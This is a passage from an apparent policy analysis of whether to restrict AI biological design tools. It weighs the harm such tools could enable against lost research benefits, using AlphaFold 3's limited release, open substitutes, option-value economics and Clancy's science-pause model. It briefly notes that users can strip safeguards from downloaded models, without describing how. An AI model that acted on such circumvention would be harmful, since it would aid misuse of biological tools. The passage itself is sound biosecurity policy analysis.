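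The switching rate for attackers is also a share of the expected harm, not of the number of attackers. Suppose 95 of 100 would-be attackers are amateurs who would give up if a tool were restricted, and the other five are a capable group that would have caused nearly all the damage. A restriction that stops only the amateurs prevents very little of the harm.

### Where each side can contradict itself

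An alternative tool that anyone can download is available to both researchers and attackers, so if it makes up for a restriction for one group, it will usually do so for the other. Opponents of a restriction overlook this when they argue that attackers can switch tools but that research would be gravely damaged. Supporters make the same mistake when they argue that researchers can easily switch but that attackers will have no alternative.

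Either position can still be coherent if switching is easier for one group than for the other. The opponent's best reason is that researchers obey rules. A company's scientists have to respect a licence that forbids commercial use, and a terrorist would ignore it. Some research also needs a particular tool, since nobody can check a published claim about one model by running a different one. Switching also takes researchers more time in total. If a thousand laboratories each spend two weeks learning a new tool, they lose nearly 40 years of work, while an attacker loses two weeks.

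A supporter's best argument for a restriction is managed access (the last row of the table), which lets vetted researchers keep using the restricted tool instead of depending on an open alternative that attackers could also use. A narrow restriction can have a similar effect, because most biologists would not have used what it blocks.

How well managed access works depends on the attacker. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and organised groups to turn such help into action by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders can get past the checks. A government laboratory gains less in relative terms because it already has specialists, and it could presumably build its own tool. Vetting therefore helps most against individuals and small groups outside established science, who are the attackers in Righetti's estimates, and least against scientists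 who have already passed it.

Some attackers may not need a design tool. Halstead points out that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. Restricting design tools changes little for an attacker content with a known virus. Restrictions matter more against someone who wants a pathogen worse than any that exists, because older methods are a much poorer substitute for design tools for that purpose.

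### AlphaFold 3 and its replacements

The best-documented example of researchers replacing a tool is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it instead offered a free web server and pseudocode, a written outline of an algorithm that a computer can't run.

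Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 through a server, without releasing the code and weights, to support research while protecting its commercial interests, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*. Biosecurity was apparently not the reason. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a trade-press report from June 2024, reports that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added biosecurity risk. The episode is therefore evidence about how fast people replace a tool and what they lack in the meantime, but not about how many attacks a restriction prevents.

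The AlphaFold 3 server allowed ten predictions a day at first and 20 later. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a new drug candidate, and the licence excluded commercial work. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature* that gathered more than 1,000 signatures. They said these limits prevented scientists from checking the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims or using the method on a large scale, and that turning the pseudocode into working software would take "months of effort".

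Restricted access to AlphaFold 3 affected some researchers much more than others. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, told GEN that a cell biologist studying one pair of proteins could enter a few jobs by hand and get a result. Scientists who develop new methods need thousands of predictions. At ten a day, 1,000 predictions take 100 days, and 10,000 take nearly three years. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University added that without the model's weights, outside researchers could not study where it succeeds and fails, which many groups had done for AlphaFold 2.

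Drug design with AlphaFold 3 continued at Isomorphic Labs, which was using it for its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe warned against overestimating the tool, writing that a better structure doesn't lead directly to a drug or improve a drug's chance of passing toxicity tests. If he is right, six months without the best structures harmed patients much less than six months without a finished treatment would have.

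Within days of the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They released the code on 11 November 2024, just before the deadline. In a mailing-list post that day, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) reported that scientists had to fill in a form to get the weights and that approval took two to three days. Later that month, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) confirmed the release in *Addendum*, a notice attached to the original paper.

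By then several teams had been rebuilding the model. They could do so because *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the original paper, came with a detailed account of the algorithm and relied on freely available data. One early replacement was Chai-1. The MIT Jameel Clinic, a university centre for AI in medicine, called it the first publicly available replication, though a closed-source one. In November the clinic released its own version, Boltz-1, with the code, weights and training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

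Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, report that they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from its published description and then changed the design where they found improvements. They say that Boltz-1 took about a quarter of the computing time to train that AlphaFold 3 did, and that it performs as well as the leading commercial models. Academics waited about six months for AlphaFold 3, and companies waited about as long for a fully open equivalent.

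According to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1 open source model predicting biomolecular structures*, the limits on AlphaFold 3 "kicked off a global race" to build a version that companies could use. Restricting a popular tool can therefore lead researchers to build a substitute, and Boltz-1 had looser terms than AlphaFold 3. Because the substitute was available to everyone, an attacker could have used it without helping to build it.

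A developer worried about misuse could try to stop others from copying a tool by withholding the method as well as the software, but that would do more harm to research, since other scientists could neither check the work nor learn from it. AlphaFold 3 was also unusually attractive to copy because drug companies wanted it, the training data were public and a dozen or so people could rebuild it. A specialised tool that interests a few hundred virologists would probably draw fewer imitators, and a restriction on it might remain effective for much longer.

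The approval process of November 2024 also gives a rough idea of how much delay vetting can cause. Two to three days is very short compared with the months that some scientists waited for clearance to work with dangerous pathogens. But Goddard was writing on the first day, so the figure is an expectation and not a measured average. The process was also not a security check. Data Phoenix reports that applicants needed an academic affiliation and that DeepMind could turn them down, so scientists at companies could not get the weights and still needed a substitute.

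### When the replacement is not as good

The invented example assumed that people who switch lose nothing. In May 2024, the obvious replacement for AlphaFold 3 was AlphaFold 2, which was nearly as good for some purposes. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) compared the two in a contest where teams predict unpublished structures. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures and picked the best.

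Antibodies are harder to model. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR*, Yin, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 80 complexes of an antibody and its target protein, and counted how often the top-ranked prediction came close to the real structure.

| Version | Candidate structures per complex | Close predictions |
|---|---|---|
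| AlphaFold 2, default | 25 | about 30% |
| AlphaFold 2, heavy use | 8,000 | nearly 50% |
| AlphaFold 3, default | 5 | about 38% |
| AlphaFold 3, heavy use | 1,000 | about 60% |

The older tool could beat the newer one's default setting, but only by producing 1,600 times as many structures. Only a laboratory with plenty of computing power could therefore replace most of what it lost. On peptides, which are short protein fragments, the two versions did about equally well when both were run many times. On T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise infected cells, a specialised version of AlphaFold 2 matched AlphaFold 3. The loss depended on the task and was greatest for people designing antibodies or drugs.

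Experts still disagree about whether the open replacements have caught up with AlphaFold 3. Yin and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 generally did better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on all three kinds of complex. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports a test in which AlphaFold 3 apparently led clearly on antibodies, with a success rate of 47.9%. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes Boltz-2 as notably better than AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies.

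Tamarind Bio, which hosts such tools for customers, says in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that its own tests confirm that three newer open models beat AlphaFold 3. The company profits when people use these models, but it also says that many earlier claims of this kind failed under independent testing. It is most likely that the open models were somewhat behind for at least a year and that some of the newest have matched or passed AlphaFold 3.

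Using several tools together also gives better results than using only the best one. When Yin and colleagues pooled the predictions of different methods, the share of antibody–peptide complexes with a close prediction rose from 41% to 59%, because the methods failed on different cases. A laboratory that loses one of four good tools therefore gets worse results, even with the other three. An analyst who assumes that a close rival fully replaces a restricted tool will underestimate the loss.

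A weaker replacement may affect attackers differently from researchers. Suppose that 80% of researchers switch to a tool that gives them 90% of the value. They lose the remaining tenth, so the benefit lost rises from 20 to 28. An attacker may need one design to cross a threshold, such as a virus that spreads well enough to cause an epidemic. If the replacement can't reach that threshold, switching doesn't help the attacker and the restriction still prevents all 150. If it can, the restriction prevents 30, barely more than the benefit lost. A restriction on the most capable tool is therefore easier to defend than one on a mid-range tool, provided that an attack would need the extra capability. Nobody outside a weapons programme is likely to test where such a threshold lies.

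### Developers abroad and general models

A rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 biological AI tools from 76 countries. One of the strongest replacements for AlphaFold 3 is Chinese. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes this model, Protenix, which ByteDance released in January 2025. In February 2026 ByteDance released a new version, which it claimed was the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a wide range of tests when trained on data up to the same date and run with the same computing budget. Protenix's licence allows commercial use.

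Halstead also warns that developers could move to another country to avoid regulation. This would weaken a national rule, and the country that made it would still lose some research benefits. Its laboratories would have to learn a foreign tool, and those whose funders or employers forbade the tool would fall behind. The world would lose less, because foreign teams would carry on, as they did in stem-cell research after 2001. An analyst who counts only domestic research will therefore estimate a larger loss than one who counts patients everywhere.

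Because users can undo the safeguards on a downloaded model, even a safeguarded one may end up as a substitute for a restricted tool.

Users can now also switch to general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, without human guidance, designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that laboratory experiments confirmed the designs. In another test they describe, every LLM agent did better than the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing instructions for laboratory robots. On a set of computer-based biology tasks, novices using LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, a far larger benefit than the 2025 trial found in the laboratory.

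A protein that binds to a target is far simpler than a working virus, and Chan and colleagues rank single proteins well below whole genomes and organisms. For now, general models probably do more to help people switch between design tools than to replace the best ones. Agents built on general models can run the software for people who can't program, which makes switching easier for both medical researchers and attackers.

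Unlike most design tools, the leading general models mostly run on the servers of a few companies, which can refuse requests. The strictest models in SecureBio's test refused nearly all the risky questions but answered most of the harmless ones. Such a model can replace a design tool for a plant scientist but not for an attacker, as supporters of restriction need, though it is also a poor replacement for a virologist. An equally capable model that people could run on their own computers would serve the scientists and the attacker alike.

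### How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

If substitutes eventually appear, a restriction delays public access from the day the tool would have been released until the day an equivalent is. For AlphaFold 3, the delay was about six months if "equivalent" means close to it on most tasks. It was 21 months if the replacement has to be better, though that figure relies on ByteDance's claim that its model is. The same restriction can therefore delay a researcher who needs good average results and an attacker who needs the very best for different lengths of time.

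A short lead doesn't by itself make a restriction a bad idea, because the harm prevented and the benefit lost both shrink in proportion to the time. A one-time setup burden doesn't shrink, so it weighs more when the lead is short. In the first row of the table, a restriction prevents 150 in harm and loses 100 in benefits each year. Suppose setting up the system adds a one-time loss of 40, an invented figure. Over six months, the restriction prevents 75 and loses 90. Over two years, it prevents 300 and loses 240. It breaks even at a lead of about ten months, which is longer than the lead AlphaFold 3 had. The effort other teams spend rebuilding the tool also counts against the restriction, although Boltz-1's faster training suggests that some of that effort wasn't wasted.

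Righetti estimates that if AI already taught laboratory skills, tools for discovering viruses would add about 36,000 expected deaths a year. Keeping all such tools from every attacker for six months would therefore prevent about 18,000, which is a rough ceiling on the benefit of a six-month delay. This calculation is illustrative and carries over the enormous uncertainty in his estimate. Restricting one tool would prevent a small part of those deaths, and if 80% of the danger moved to other tools, it would prevent only a fifth of that part. When a capability is already public, a restriction gains no time, much like the case in Clancy's model where stopping science comes too late.

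The ceiling also assumes that the danger ends on a fixed date regardless of the restriction, but it may often end only when defenders catch up. Suppose defenders need three years to develop a protection against what a tool makes possible, and can start only once they have the tool. If the restriction keeps the tool from everybody for six months, the three dangerous years begin six months later and last just as long. Researchers lose six months of benefit, and the restriction only delays the attack. If vetted defenders have the tool from the first day of the restriction, they finish two and a half years after its public release, which shortens the dangerous period by a sixth.

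A lead over other tools therefore does the most good when people working on defence can use the tool. In the six months before AlphaFold 3's code came out, a vaccine researcher outside Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and their partners had the same daily limit on predictions as every other outside user.

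## Releases that cannot be recalled and defences that arrive late

Developers can also use the time that a restriction gains to find out whether a tool is dangerous. They have to do this before they publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that anyone can download published weights, change them and run them privately. A licence adds little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI. By contrast, a government or developer can lift a restriction at any time, although the stem-cell case showed that not all of the lost research is recovered.

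### What waiting is worth

Economists studying land use worked out how to treat such choices in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that comparing average outcomes leads planners to make irreversible choices too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. By waiting, planners could learn more about the forests' value before deciding whether to build, but once they built the road they couldn't act on anything they learned later. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

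Suppose a new design tool yields 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but has a probability q of being dangerous, in which case releasing it also does 300 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 100 − 300q. If the developer instead waits a year, learns whether the tool is dangerous and releases it only if it is safe, the expected value is 90(1 − q), which is nine years of benefit times the chance that the tool is safe.

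| Chance that the tool is dangerous (q) | Release now | Wait a year, release only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 88 |
| 4.8% | 86 | 86 |
| 20% | 40 | 72 |
| 33% | 0 | 60 |

Waiting a year is better than releasing immediately once q exceeds about 4.8%. The delay gives up 10 units of benefit for certain. If the tool is dangerous, waiting avoids a loss of 300 but gives up the 90 units of benefit from the remaining nine years, a net gain of 210. The break-even value of q is therefore 10/210. An analyst who asked only whether immediate release does more good than harm would approve any tool with q below 33%, including many that the developer should have held for a year.

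Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W])

R and W are the later values of releasing and withholding, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the average result for someone who chooses knowing only the averages. Learning the truth can't lead to a worse choice on average, so the option value is never negative. When q is 20%, the two terms are 72 and 30, and the option value is 42. The year's delay loses 10 units, so waiting is worth 32 units more than an immediate release. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used only the averages.

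### When a year's wait gains little

The option value comes entirely from learning. If a year of tests teaches the developer nothing, the decision is the same as before except that nine years of benefit remain instead of ten, so waiting has lost 10 units. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

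Developers of biological tools may learn about the dangers slowly, since nobody can safely test the worst ones in full. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says evaluators can easily detect a jump in a model's abilities in computer security, but would usually need slow and expensive laboratory experiments to do so in biology.

Other developers can also make the wait useless. Let s be the share of dangerous tools that a year of tests would catch, and let c be the chance that another team publishes an equivalent tool at the end of the year, whatever the tests show. Waiting then beats immediate release only if

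q > 4.8% / (s × (1 − c))

If the tests would catch half of the dangerous tools and no rival is likely, the break-even value of q doubles to 9.5%. A 50% chance of a rival doubles it again, to 19%. When s × (1 − c) is below one-seventh, waiting is never the best choice, and the developer should release the tool at once if q is below 33% and never release it otherwise.

For general chatbots, c may be high. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. They describe a test of "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A tool that matches one already in circulation passes easily. The test works less well for a series of releases, since each could add little to the one before while the total danger grew.

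Even if every developer is cautious, one of them may still release something harmful. *Differential Technology Development* discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose 20 well-meaning teams could each publish a dangerous tool, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Teams that pool their evidence first are less likely to make the mistake.

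Besides publishing the weights or doing nothing, a developer can run the tool on its own server and switch it off if it proves dangerous. Suppose the harm in the example builds up at a steady 30 units a year. A hosted tool that proves dangerous after a year has yielded 10 units of benefit and caused 30 units of harm, so hosting is worth 100 − 120q on average. That is 76 when q is 20%, slightly better than waiting. But an attacker who needs only one design could do all the damage in the first week, and AlphaFold 3 showed how much a server can limit researchers.

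*Beyond the Binary* recommends keeping most systems open and letting only credentialed researchers download those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. This keeps some of the option value, which would be lost if one of those researchers leaked a copy.

### What a delay makes permanent

The most serious objection to waiting is that people who die during the delay are also lost for good. The 10 units lost in the example already include those deaths. Waiting still has option value, because a developer who waited by mistake can release the tool after a year and stop the loss, but a mistaken release can't be undone. The objection becomes stronger as the yearly benefit grows. If the tool yielded 20 units a year instead of 10, the break-even value of q would rise from 4.8% to 16.7%.

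The OECD chapter describes the same structure in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that happens during a delay can't be reversed, so an analyst has to count both. In a pandemic, delaying a tool by a year could do far more harm than a year's delay to ordinary research, so a developer might reasonably release a tool that was worth holding back a year earlier.

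Another reply is that temporary rules tend to stay. Sandberg notes that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the United States, secrecy orders on patents reduced later invention even after the government rescinded them. The margarine ban lasted because an industry profited from it. It isn't clear who would profit from keeping biologists away from a design tool, though companies that sell a rival tool might. If a one-year wait had a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, the wait would be worth 72(1 − q), and the break-even value of q would rise to about 12%.

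Few people have measured option values. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. The same may be true of design tools. In the example, the break-even value moves from 4.8% to 19% under changes to s and c that reasonable people could dispute, and nobody has measured q to compare with it.

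### When the restricted tool is also the defence

The example keeps the tool's benefits and dangers separate, but some of the benefits, such as faster vaccines, reduce the danger. A restriction that slows defenders can therefore increase the harm it is meant to reduce, and it also makes natural pandemics worse.

An illustrative calculation with figures from earlier sections shows that even a small delay to vaccines and treatments could outweigh the benefit of a restriction. Natural pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 cause nearly 500,000 expected deaths a year, and human-caused ones would add 45,000. A restriction that removes a tenth of the human-caused risk would prevent 4,500 deaths a year. If it also delayed vaccines and treatments enough to make every pandemic 1% deadlier, natural pandemics would kill about 5,000 more people a year, which is more than the restriction would save. The superforecasters'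 answers implied at least 120,000 expected deaths a year from engineered pathogens. On that figure, the restriction would prevent 12,000 deaths a year and would save lives overall until the delay made pandemics about 2% deadlier.

In a pandemic that kills 15 million people, a 1% increase in deaths is 150,000 people. The lower of Watson and colleagues' two totals for lives saved by COVID-19 vaccination works out at 40,000 a day, so delaying vaccines by four days would be enough to cause that increase. By Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate, it would take a delay of nearly three months. Restricting a design tool would probably delay vaccines by only a few days in an emergency, since testing and manufacturing take most of the time. Restrictions could cause longer delays before a pandemic, when researchers are trying to design vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

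Managed access avoids most of this drawback if it reaches the right people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes for vetted users. In September 2026 The Irish Times reported that most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable, Anthropic's leading model, would go to the older Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that access programmes could build on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. That approach would suit large companies better than a university group or a public health laboratory in a poor country.

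### Advancing protection first

Even if developers will eventually build a dangerous technology whatever anyone does, governments and funders can influence what arrives before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this proposal into a principle for research funding and regulation, and was later published in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024).

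The approach uses three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. For example, a developer might build weak points into a pathogen that a laboratory has to study. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, leave the risky technology unchanged and limit the damage. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For example, some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and a method that doesn't rely on a virus could protect the animals without the danger of a spreading virus.

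Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, argues from the history of bans that speeding up protection is often easier than stopping a threat. A ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas a vaccine needs only one willing funder. Bans have worked best when the technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. They tend to fail against technologies that are cheap, portable and attractive, as many design tools are. He also notes that bans restrain research more than they restrain misuse.

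In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks the case for differential technological development undersells bans. He compares bans to door locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. His main objection is that people often can't agree on which technologies are defensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has used it to protect his own side. Bostrom's 2002 paper treated a development as neutral for security, in most cases, if it helped offence and defence equally.

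Many design tools, including those that predict immune escape, are hard to classify for the same reason. It makes more sense to apply the principle to projects and users than to tools, by funding broad vaccines and better detection and giving defenders access first. Chan and colleagues list similar priorities, including AI-enabled monitoring for pathogens and privileged access to leading models for qualified defenders. Sandbrink and colleagues describe the approach as one lens among several, not a substitute for wider governance.

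### Whether defence keeps pace

The clearest defensive success so far, though a small one, is a vaccine component that researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax designed with machine learning (Euronews, *Scientists design first ‘universal vaccine’ with the help of AI*, 2026). It is meant to protect against the whole group of coronaviruses that includes those behind SARS and COVID-19. In the first trial, described in Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, 39 healthy volunteers tolerated it well, but their immune response was modest and variable. Neutralising antibodies rose slightly against Delta and Omicron, with little activity against the original strain or the SARS virus. Earlier vaccinations and infections probably made the results harder to interpret, so the trial doesn't show that the design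 failed.

Ainnocence (2026), a company that designs antibodies with AI, reports that it tested 70 designs in the laboratory for a study it published in May 2025. Ten neutralised Delta and one neutralised Omicron, a variant missing from the data used to make the designs. The company says it can go from a target to usable antibody candidates in about 30 days instead of three to six months. These figures come from the company's own press release and cover only the design stage.

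An attacker can skip the trials and regulatory approval that a defence needs. The Cambridge trial recruited participants during successive waves of Omicron, and its results came out in 2026, so even a first safety trial can take years to report. Defenders can catch up only if they do much of this work before an attack. But a broad vaccine is also useful against natural outbreaks, so it can justify its cost even if no attack ever comes.

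Screening of DNA orders has also progressed slowly. Edward You, who worked on the subject for the FBI, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the 2010 American framework still sets the basic approach of checking both the customer and the sequence. Officials made more progress on lists of dangerous sequences than on judging customers' intentions. He wants AI's use in biosecurity to get at least as much attention as its threats. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared", but also said that scientists had not agreed on how large the risk from AI is.

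Faster defensive research also leads to more accidents, because more laboratories run more experiments. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, recommends that users prove they meet biosafety standards before they get managed access to the models with the riskiest biological capabilities. That would exclude some careless laboratories, and probably also some competent ones that can't afford certification.

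## Two models that count both sides

Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and RAND have each weighed the benefits of research against the harm of a biological catastrophe in a single calculation. Clancy asked whether the world would be better off if science moved more slowly, and RAND asked whether the European Union should make companies screen the DNA orders they receive. Each produced an estimate that a similar calculation for a biological design tool would need, though neither calculation is about such a tool.

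### A one-year pause in science

When he built his model, Clancy was running a programme to make science more productive, for example by finding better ways to choose research projects. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described how this could backfire. If his grants brought forward a cheap genetic-engineering technology by one year, and somebody used it to start a pandemic in that year, the harm could outweigh everything else the faster science had achieved.

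Clancy calls the period after such a discovery the "time of perils". During it, everyone faces an added yearly chance, d, of dying in a biological catastrophe that the new technology made possible. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year, which delays the time of perils by a year. The break-even value, d*, is the value of d at which the two worlds are equally good.

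He first works this out for a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils begins. Suppose each of them would have a lifetime's wellbeing of U. A year of science exposes the child to one more dangerous year, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. If higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a proportion x, and better health raises it by y, the gain is about (x + y)U. The two sides are equal when

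d* = (x + y)/2

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. He measures wellbeing on a scale where a year of healthy life is worth 2 and a 1% rise in income is worth about 0.01. The extra income is worth 0.0025 a year, and dividing by 2 gives an x of 0.125%. For y, he starts from a world life expectancy of 72.8 years, which was rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with about 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which lengthens a life by 0.261%.

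The break-even is therefore (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2% a year. Clancy doubts that either input is wrong by much more than a factor of two, so he puts d* between 0.1% and 0.4%. But some of the steps behind x and y are guesses. He says he chose "a bit arbitrarily" how far a pause would slow inventions that draw directly on science, and he starts from the assumption that half the gains in life expectancy come purely from science.

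### Why the fuller models give a lower break-even

The fuller versions cover the whole population instead of one family. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to reach the average person: 20 to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to spread. An engineered pandemic would cross borders within weeks or months, and he expects the time of perils to begin about 15 years from now. He also discounts future effects by 2% a year for the chance that AI, or less probably something else, changes the world so much that past trends no longer help to predict it. At that rate, a benefit 74 years away keeps 22% of its weight, while a danger 15 years away keeps 74%.

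In the simpler of his two versions, pausing science permanently lowers population growth by a small amount, and people who are never born count as a loss. The more realistic version assumes that health gains shrink as life expectancy approaches its limit and that the number of births stays the same, so only early deaths count. The table gives the value of a dollar spent on science as a multiple of the value of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

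| Added yearly risk of death (d) | Simpler version | More realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (biorisk experts) | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even, where science is worth nothing | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

Clancy calculated d for each group from its answers in the 2022 tournament. The experts' figure is about a quarter of the simpler version's break-even of 0.1545%, and the superforecasters' is about one-seventieth. Biological attacks would have to kill 1% of the world's population every six and a half years to reach that break-even. If an analyst counts only deaths and leaves out the possibility that civilisation ends, science is clearly worth continuing on either group's figures.

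The two versions' estimates of the value of science differ almost fivefold, but their break-evens differ by only about 15%. The break-even is therefore the more dependable result, although it depends on the lag and the discount rate. As a rough illustration, assuming a 5% yearly chance of upheaval instead of 2% would give a break-even of between 0.02% and 0.03%, below the experts' figure. If new discoveries reached the average person in 30 years instead of 74, the break-even would nearly double. AI might plausibly change both the chance of upheaval and the lag, with opposite effects on the break-even.

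### Just in time or too late

Clancy uses two extreme cases to test the assumption about when the danger begins. In the "just in time" case, the time of perils starts next year unless science stops now. This is the least favourable timing for science, but it lowers the break-even only from 0.1545% to 0.132%. Using the experts' figures, a dollar spent on science is still worth 227 times a dollar given away, compared with 239 times when the danger is 15 years off.

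In the "too late" case, the time of perils has already begun, or scientists have already published the discoveries that will cause it, so stopping science would not delay it. The return on science is 330 using the superforecasters' figures and 305 using the experts', and no level of danger short of certain death makes a pause worthwhile. Science is worth somewhat less when the danger is greater, because fewer people survive to enjoy its benefits.

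For a design tool, these results suggest that it is very useful to ask whether a restriction can still postpone the danger, and that working out exactly when the danger will begin adds little. Even if the tool is already public, a restriction may postpone the danger by stopping the release of a stronger successor.

He considers a third possibility, in which faster science also ends the danger sooner. Funders and scientists respond quickly to new threats. For example, about 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 were about COVID-19. If faster science brought defences forward as much as weapons, people would spend less time in danger, and speeding up science would be worthwhile at much higher values of d.

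### What extinction does to the result

The calculation changes if an engineered pandemic could end civilisation. Clancy adds a second risk, d_x, the yearly chance of such an event during the time of perils. He estimates it at 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0229% from the experts'. The expected loss from an extra year of danger is d_x multiplied by the value of the future that would be lost.

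To put a size on that future, he measures it in years of the present world's total wellbeing. His results imply that a year of science is worth only about 0.02 to 0.03 of such a year, or 8 to 11 days, in the version with realistic health. Faster science therefore does harm overall if

d_x × (value of the future) > 0.02 to 0.03

A pause is better if the future is worth more than 95 years of present wellbeing, using the experts' figures, or more than about 19,000 years, using the superforecasters'. The simpler version gives thresholds of 472 and about 91,000 years. Many people would expect humanity to have more than a century of good life ahead, so the experts' figures, if right, would reverse Clancy's verdict on science. If the superforecasters are right, the answer depends on how the analyst values the very long run. For a future much like the present, with incomes growing by 1% a year, the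 19,000-year threshold corresponds to an annual discount rate of about 0.05%, and the 95-year threshold to a rate of 1.4%.

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures, partly because the participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at three in four. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50% chance that new discoveries would affect the danger and, if they would, a 50% chance that faster science could not shorten the dangerous period. Together, these estimates imply about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

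Clancy does not calculate an expected value, partly because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience, but the result could undercut his conclusion. A 6% chance of an added extinction risk of 0.0229% comes to about 0.0014%. As an illustration, that risk would outweigh the benefits of a year of science if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing. This calculation leaves out the equal chance, by his estimate, that the experts are right and faster science shortens the period of danger, which might offset much of the loss. Someone who accepts his probabilities could therefore reasonably reach either answer.

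He advises pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals, with separate policies. He compares this to climate policy, where a government can encourage economic growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time.

### From all of science to one tool

Clancy's pause stops cancer research, astronomy and virology alike. He chose this because he wanted to know whether to support policies that nobody can aim at particular subjects, such as making it easier for skilled scientists to immigrate. He told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy is selective in its biosecurity work, where it funds some research and turns down other projects because of the risk. He left the dangers of AI out of the model because companies, more than university scientists, advance that technology.

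A restriction on a design tool affects a much smaller part of science, and may affect a larger part of the danger. Let a be the share of a year's scientific benefit that the restriction gives up, and b the share of the added danger that it removes for that year. Because the loss in Clancy's model rises almost in proportion to d, the restriction is worthwhile if

a/b < d/d*

With the realistic break-even of 0.1315%, the right-hand side is about 29% for the experts' figure and 1.6% for the superforecasters'. A restriction that removes 5% of the added danger could therefore give up at most 1.5% of the benefit of all science and still be worthwhile on the experts' figure, or 0.08% on the superforecasters'. This calculation is illustrative and ignores extinction. Including it would allow larger losses on both figures.

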